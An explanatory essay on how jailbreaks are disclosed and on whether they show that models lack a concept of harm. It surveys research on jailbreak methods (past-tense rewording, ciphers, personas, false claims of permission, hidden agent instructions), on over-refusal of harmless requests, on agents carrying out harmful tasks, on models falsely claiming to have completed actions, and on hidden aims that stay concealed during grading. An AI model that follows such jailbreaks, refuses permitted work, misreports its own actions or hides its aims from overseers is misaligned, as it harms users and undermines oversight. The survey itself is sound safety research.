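A public scale helps outsiders only if developers apply it fairly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade jailbreak reports about their own models, usually by rules they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to call a new jailbreak minor. It may also fear that a written record of a known danger will count against it in court.

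Many researchers have no good way to report a jailbreak. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered specific reporting routes. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers had to join the company's bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could stop them from telling governments or other affected developers. Google relied on feedback buttons in its products and argued that such problems need long-term work rather than a disclosure programme.

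In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had elicited step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but argue that the agreements go further than safety requires, since they can continue after the fix. They also point out that Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks has no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have settled the timing with the company. But that programme covers only cyber misuse and pays nothing. Both have a stake in the issue, because Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of these companies.

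They want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Later, a separate clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and set a deadline for publication. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre, but a reported jailbreak can be fixed only if the developer chooses to respond.

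## Do jailbreaks show that models lack a concept of harm?

A severity grade measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, but not what it reveals about the model. Many people conclude from jailbreaks that safety training teaches a model which phrasings to refuse, and not what makes a request harmful. The argument has three steps:

1. A model that grasped harm would refuse a harmful request in any wording it could understand.
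2. Models refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another.
3. So safety training has taught them cues for refusing, and not the concept.

The second step is well established. GPT-4o, for example, answered most harmful requests once they were reworded in the past tense. The first step is more doubtful. It assumes that a model with a concept of harm would always act on it, even under attack and in any role, and that the text always reveals the harm. Critics have challenged each assumption.

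Suppose a cooking assistant was trained to refuse requests for soup recipes but learned only to react to the word "soup". It would give a minestrone recipe to anyone who described the dish without using the word, and it would refuse to explain the "primordial soup" in which life may have begun. Jailbreaks show that models miss harmful requests. If models rely on similar cues instead of a concept of harm, they should also refuse harmless requests, and researchers have tested for this separately.

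### Harmless questions that models refuse

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning, such as "coke". Others concern violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or the private details of a fictional character. Another 200 questions change a few words to make the request harmful, so that a question about killing a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person.

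Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Without the system prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 refused 6.4% of the harmless questions outright and 2% in part, and it refused all but one of the harmful questions. An early Mistral model refused almost no harmless questions, but it complied with even the most harmful ones.

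Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. But Llama 2 often refused questions it had interpreted correctly. It refused 24 of 25 questions about violent acts in safe settings such as games and sport, although it mostly identified the setting correctly. When asked about killing time at an airport, it declined to promote anything harmful and then listed ways to pass the time.

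In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated harmless prompts that models might refuse. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and reworded them to be harmless, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. The researchers also made a hard set of about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three leading models. Refusal rates on this set are high because of how the prompts were chosen, but they can still be used to compare models.

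| Family | Older model | Refused | Newer model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 Opus | 91.0% | 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 version | 57.4% | January 2024 version | 12.7% |
| Llama | 2 70B | 96.0% | 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Gemini | 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Most of the safer models were therefore safer partly because they refused more prompts of all kinds. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo refused far fewer harmless prompts than the older version, but it refused only 62% of harmful ones.

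Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This correlation shows that models separate the two imperfectly, but it doesn't show that they judge requests by wording instead of harm. Two models equally good at recognizing harm would produce the same pattern if one refused more readily.

Over-refusal has fallen in many text models but remains common elsewhere. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio-input models on harmless queries that seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Every model refused less on average when it also received a written description of the background.

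### How much a single word matters

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how individual words affect eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took 130 harmful prompts that all the models had answered and added one alarming word, unrelated to the request, to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

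They also took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one word with a milder synonym. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. The same kind of swap in harmful prompts lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, though the answers became only slightly more harmful.

These experiments show that models react to words, but adding a word can also change what the user seems to be asking for. In another test, the researchers added highly alarming words to harmless prompts, and in nearly all the resulting refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. The model may have misread the prompt as a strange request and refused that, rather than just reacting to the word.

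Kwon found that the model refused every harmful request from AdvBench, whether or not it contained typical trigger words, and that the internal harm score was equally high in both cases. Among harmless prompts, the model refused 59% of the alarming-sounding ones and 8% of ordinary ones. So alarming words could cause a refusal, but they weren't necessary for the model to refuse a harmful request. AdvBench requests are blatant, however, and because the model refused all of them, the test couldn't have detected a small effect of wording.

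Together, these results support the conclusion that refusal depends partly on cues and partly on something that tracks harm better than a list of words would. This conclusion is weaker than the argument's third step.

### Models that recognise harm and still help

If a model can tell that a request is harmful and helps anyway, it has some concept of harm but doesn't reliably act on it. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, which supports this explanation of jailbreaks. Researchers have also tested the explanation without looking inside the models, by asking a model to judge a request or an answer.

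*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) found that models could identify attacked inputs and outputs with high accuracy, even with adversarial suffixes, which defeated the safeguard classifier Llama Guard. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second, "honest" persona into a model to review what the model had just written. In 30 attempts to jailbreak only the main persona, the reviewer never passed a harmful answer. But an automated attacker that also targeted the reviewer succeeded after four attempts on average.

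Models act on their judgments of harm more consistently in some subjects than in others. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that open models clearly identified a practice as harmful and still gave substantial guidance on it in 4% of cases about trafficking, 53% about scientific fraud and 79% about surveillance. If models were generally unable to act on the harm they recognize, these rates would not vary so widely. More likely, developers train much harder against some harms than others. People also disagree more about surveillance, which employers and governments often carry out legally.

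Training may be able to close the gap between recognising a risk and answering safely. *GrandGuard* (2026) tested chatbots on risks to older people and measured this gap by subtracting the share of safe answers from the share of prompts the model labelled unsafe. Many models labelled prompts unsafe but still answered them unsafely. Claude Sonnet models labelled most of the prompts unsafe and gave safe answers even more often.

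The gap between recognising harmful tasks and refusing them is starker in agents that operate a computer or a phone, because they carry out the tasks. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested phone-using agents on 144 harmful tasks, then asked them to judge the same tasks instead of doing them. The agents recognised harmful tasks far more reliably than they refused them. Neurons linked to safety were also much less active when the agents acted than when they judged.

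This last result suggests that an agent may not be recognising the harm while it acts. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with tasks in which the harm becomes clear only from facts on different screens. When researchers showed computer-using agents all the pages and asked for a verdict, the agents that reasoned first said to stop on 90 to 97% of harmful tasks and on only 9 to 15% of matching harmless ones. When agents were about to confirm an action, they said to stop on 29 to 45% of harmful tasks if the crucial fact was on the current page, but on only 2 to 14% if they had read it several screens earlier. A model can therefore have all it needs to recognise harm and still not do so when it acts.

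The best evidence that a model can still recognize harm after it has completely stopped refusing comes from models whose weights researchers changed. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed the refusals of two small open models in several ways. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers complied with almost all harmful requests, but still rated the same requests as serious violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Models fine-tuned on harmful examples also complied, but largely lost this judgment.

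Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to reflect on safety before answering. On a scale from 1 to 5, harmfulness fell from 5.0 to 1.0 in the Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in the fine-tuned one. This fits their view that reflection works by drawing on the surviving judgment, but the Llama results don't. Harmfulness there fell from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after fine-tuning, so reflection helped about as much whether or not the judgment had survived.

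Some jailbreaks succeed even though the model still recognizes the request as harmful, but others weaken that recognition. In the tests by Chua and colleagues, hiding a request in a programming task weakened the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that the drop in the harmfulness signal also depended on the model, and was much larger in Vicuna 13B than in MPT 7B. In Qwen 14B, one roleplay jailbreak succeeded 97% of the time while weakening the signal only modestly.

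Even when a model is asked to judge a request and correctly calls it harmful, it may be responding to cues such as alarming words.

### Image classifiers fail too

Researchers don't usually treat adversarial examples, the slightly altered pictures that fool image classifiers, as evidence about a classifier's values. Carlini et al. and Zaremba et al. both studied attacks on language models as a version of the same problem. If they are right, jailbreaks exploit a general weakness of neural networks, and we should expect similar failures with any concept a model has learned.

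Failures outside safety suggest that a jailbreak can succeed even when a model has a concept of harm. The attacks by Zaremba and colleagues also worked on arithmetic, but the model could solve such problems without the attack, so it would be odd to conclude that it had learned nothing about arithmetic.

This explanation works well for adversarial suffixes, which a program has to search for. It is much less convincing for jailbreaks that just put a request in the past tense or translate it into Zulu. If an image classifier failed on most black-and-white photographs, we wouldn't need an attacker to explain the failures, because the classifier would be bad at recognising objects.

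The comparison with other networks can also support the argument it is meant to rebut. *Which Words a Model Fears* cites a series of studies from 2018 onwards that found classifiers rely on surface cues. If other networks fail because they have learned cues instead of concepts, the weakness is general and the cue argument is right about all of them.

In the same tests, longer reasoning protected the model's arithmetic but not its refusals of freely reworded harmful requests. The researchers attributed the difference to unclear rules about harm, a problem that arithmetic doesn't have.

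### A different character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. The developer's prompt and training set up a helpful assistant, but the user's messages also become part of the script and can change the role. On this account, a model needs some grasp of harm to play either a careful assistant or a reckless one, and a jailbreak changes which character the model plays without changing what it has learned.

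"Role play with large language models" compares the character a chatbot plays to the hidden object in a game of 20 questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't choose one at the start. If the user gives up, asks for the answer, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. In the same way, a range of characters fits the conversation so far, and each new line narrows that range.

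Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) goes further. It proposes that training a model to have some property makes the exact opposite easier to bring out, and names the effect after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo gives three related reasons:

- Texts that state a rule often go on to describe people breaking it.
- A detailed description of a character takes a lot of information, but turning it into the opposite takes very little more.
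- Stories tend to pair a hero with a villain who has the reverse traits.

Nardo also conjectures that long conversations drift towards the bad character and stay there, because a single rude reply rules out the good character, while a polite reply could come from a good character or a bad one pretending to be good.

The conjecture overlooks how the odds change in the meantime. Suppose the cooking assistant is equally likely to be a loyal character, who always refuses requests for soup, or a secret soup lover, who refuses half the time. After $n$ refusals,

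$$P(\text{soup lover} \mid n \text{ refusals}) = \frac{(1/2)^n}{1+(1/2)^n}$$

This is about 3% after five refusals and 0.1% after ten. The chance that the assistant ever gives a recipe is at most the original 50%, however long the conversation lasts. A user can raise the odds by adding text that fits the soup lover, as many-shot prompts do, but making the conversation longer doesn't raise them by itself.

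LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* page counts most chatbot jailbreaks, including DAN, as examples of the effect. That seems too broad, since the DAN prompt is an explicit request for a rule-breaking character. A model could produce one by following instructions, without any special tendency towards opposites.

Later research has looked for characters in the models' activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave three open models 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The main difference among the roles was how much they resembled the usual assistant. The researchers defined the axis as

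$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

where $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar h_r$ is the average when it fully plays role $r$.

Pushing activations away from the assistant end of the axis made the models more likely to adopt other personas. Keeping activations within a normal range along the axis reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks without weakening the models' abilities. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

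*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) links successful jailbreaks to a harmful character more directly. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated an "evil" direction, while plain harmful requests that failed did not. But the main comparison used a model already fine-tuned to be evil. It also didn't separate a prompt's success from its use of a persona, because only the successful prompts had one. Successful jailbreaks without a persona would have been a better comparison.

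Traits also have less predictable effects than the account suggests. When Park and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a conscientious personality, which ought to make a model more careful, one attack became far more successful, while PAIR's success rate rose by only 4 percentage points and AutoDAN's did not rise. In experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, a roleplay prompt's persona mattered much less than its scenario and closing instructions. Many jailbreaks, such as questions in the past tense, don't ask the model to adopt a persona at all.

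### When the text doesn't reveal the harm

In some jailbreaks, users lie about themselves. A penetration tester and a burglar may ask the same question about a router, but only the tester should get an answer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends largely on context.

The limit is easy to state. If a share $q$ of the people who send a particular text mean harm, then a model that answers makes a mistake with a share $q$ of them, and a model that refuses makes one with the remaining $1-q$. The lowest possible error rate is

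$$\min(q,\ 1-q)$$

If 1,000 people send a model the same text and 50 of them mean harm, a model that reads only the text will make at least 50 mistakes, however good its concept of harm is. The concept can only help the model decide which mistakes are worse.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) applies the point to agents that act through software tools. It argues that no training can make an agent's actions safe, because the user's intent and authority are missing from the text. It recommends that developers instead give each agent only the permissions its task requires and check its actions outside the model.

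Its main example better supports the cue argument. A hidden instruction told an agent to delete a user's account as part of a supposed test. The ordinary model refused, but a model trained to resist attacks carried out such instructions 78% of the time, because they contained none of the words it had learned to treat as dangerous. The text must have contained enough reason for caution, since the ordinary model refused.

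The idea that jailbreaks work by deception fits false claims of permission well, and these are the most common method in the Talos logs. It doesn't fit ciphers, suffixes and repeated attempts, because they leave the request as harmful as before and usually add no innocent explanation. Many tests also use requests that almost no honest purpose would justify.

### Obeying a harmful user and having harmful aims

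A jailbroken model that answers a request it was trained to refuse is doing what the user wanted, which is different from pursuing aims of its own. Shanahan and colleagues accept that jailbreaks show the range of characters a model can play, including nasty ones. They reject the view, held by some people, that a jailbreak exposes a chatbot's true self, and think it a mistake to see jailbreaks as "revealing an entity with its own agenda".

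Kabir and Tiganj found a side effect that also looks more like obedience than malice. The models they had trained to comply with harmful requests began to agree to everything. They claimed to have completed actions they had no means of taking, and invented facts about things that don't exist.

Jailbreaks can't show that a model has no aims of its own, because they could succeed whether or not it has them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold in *The Persona Selection Model* that training refines one of the many characters learned in pretraining, the Assistant. They leave open whether anything outside that character has aims. The underlying model might be like an actor with its own reasons for playing the part, or more like a machine that runs a simulation and has no aims.

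Good refusals don't establish what a model's aims are either. A model with hidden aims might refuse every harmful request from users, since helping with those requests may not serve its aims. Nardo similarly argues that training wouldn't remove a bad character that behaves well whenever it is being graded, because it earns the same rewards as a good one.

Jailbreaks show that a model that behaves well on the inputs a developer tested can still behave badly on inputs the developer didn't think of. Tests for whether a model has hidden aims of its own have the same limitation.

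It may not matter much to the victim whether a model is only playing a character. Shanahan and colleagues note that if a chatbot can send emails or use other tools, it can cause real harm by playing a character who does harm.

### Why refusal rates can't settle the question

If jailbreaks are weak evidence that a model lacks a concept of harm, resisting them is also weak evidence that it has one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four open models with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They sent each request plainly and then in code, with its letters replaced by lookalike characters and a note asking the model to work with the encoding. Most tests of this kind send only the harmful half. With both halves, the researchers could calculate a harm gap, the difference between the two refusal rates:

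$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

All four models refused at least 91% of encoded harmful requests. Llama also refused 99% of the harmless requests, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful, while Qwen still distinguished between the two. An ordinary test, which uses only harmful requests, would miss this difference and rate all four models about equally safe, with Llama slightly ahead.

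To find out what Llama was reacting to, the researchers kept the note about an encoding but left the request in normal letters. Llama then refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 10% without the note. Most of the effect on Llama therefore came from the note rather than the encoding. Qwen refused only 12% of harmless requests in the same test.

A model can also make progress that its refusal rate doesn't show. Between the first and last published stages of Tülu 3's training, its refusal rate on encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%. But the model became much more willing to answer encoded harmless requests, so its harm gap rose from 20 points to 46.

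Refusing everything written in lookalike letters may be a sensible policy, since few honest users write that way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take no position on that, but argue that the usual score can't distinguish this policy from an ability to recognise harm. The models were small, and the main comparison used only one encoding. Llama's gap was 0 with that encoding but 18 points with a second, so whether the gap disappears depends on the encoding as well as the model.

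### Observations that would tell the views apart

A large harm gap isn't proof of a concept either, because a word filter could produce the same gap if the harmful requests were also the ones with alarming words. A better test would include harmful and harmless requests, each written in both alarming and neutral language. If models relied on cues, they would refuse the alarming versions more often, whether or not the requests were harmful. Kwon's comparison is a start, but it would need harmful requests that the model doesn't always refuse, and harmless ones from the same source.

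To test whether models recognise harm but fail to act on it, researchers should measure recognition during the jailbreak rather than in a separate conversation. Suppose the harm signal stays high in most successful attacks, and strengthening its link to refusal also stops new kinds of attack without making models refuse more harmless requests. Then the failure occurs after recognition. Chua and colleagues' training method has passed an early version of this test on four kinds of jailbreak. If the signal usually disappears, the evidence favours the cue argument more.

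If the comparison with image classifiers holds, safety should be no easier to break than other skills. An experimenter could test this by giving the same search program the same number of attempts to make a model help with something harmful and to make it misidentify the language of a sentence. If the model fails only at safety, something is wrong with safety training in particular.

If jailbreaks work by changing the character a model plays, holding the model near the assistant end of its axis should stop ciphers and past-tense questions as well as persona prompts. Lu and colleagues report success against persona jailbreaks, the kind their account most obviously predicts this would stop. If ciphers and past-tense questions still work, changes of character would explain only part of the problem.

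Deception is the simplest explanation to check. Researchers could repeat a successful jailbreak and add the truth about who is asking and why. If the model now refuses, it had been misled about the facts, but if it still complies, the failure needs another explanation because the model had enough information to refuse.
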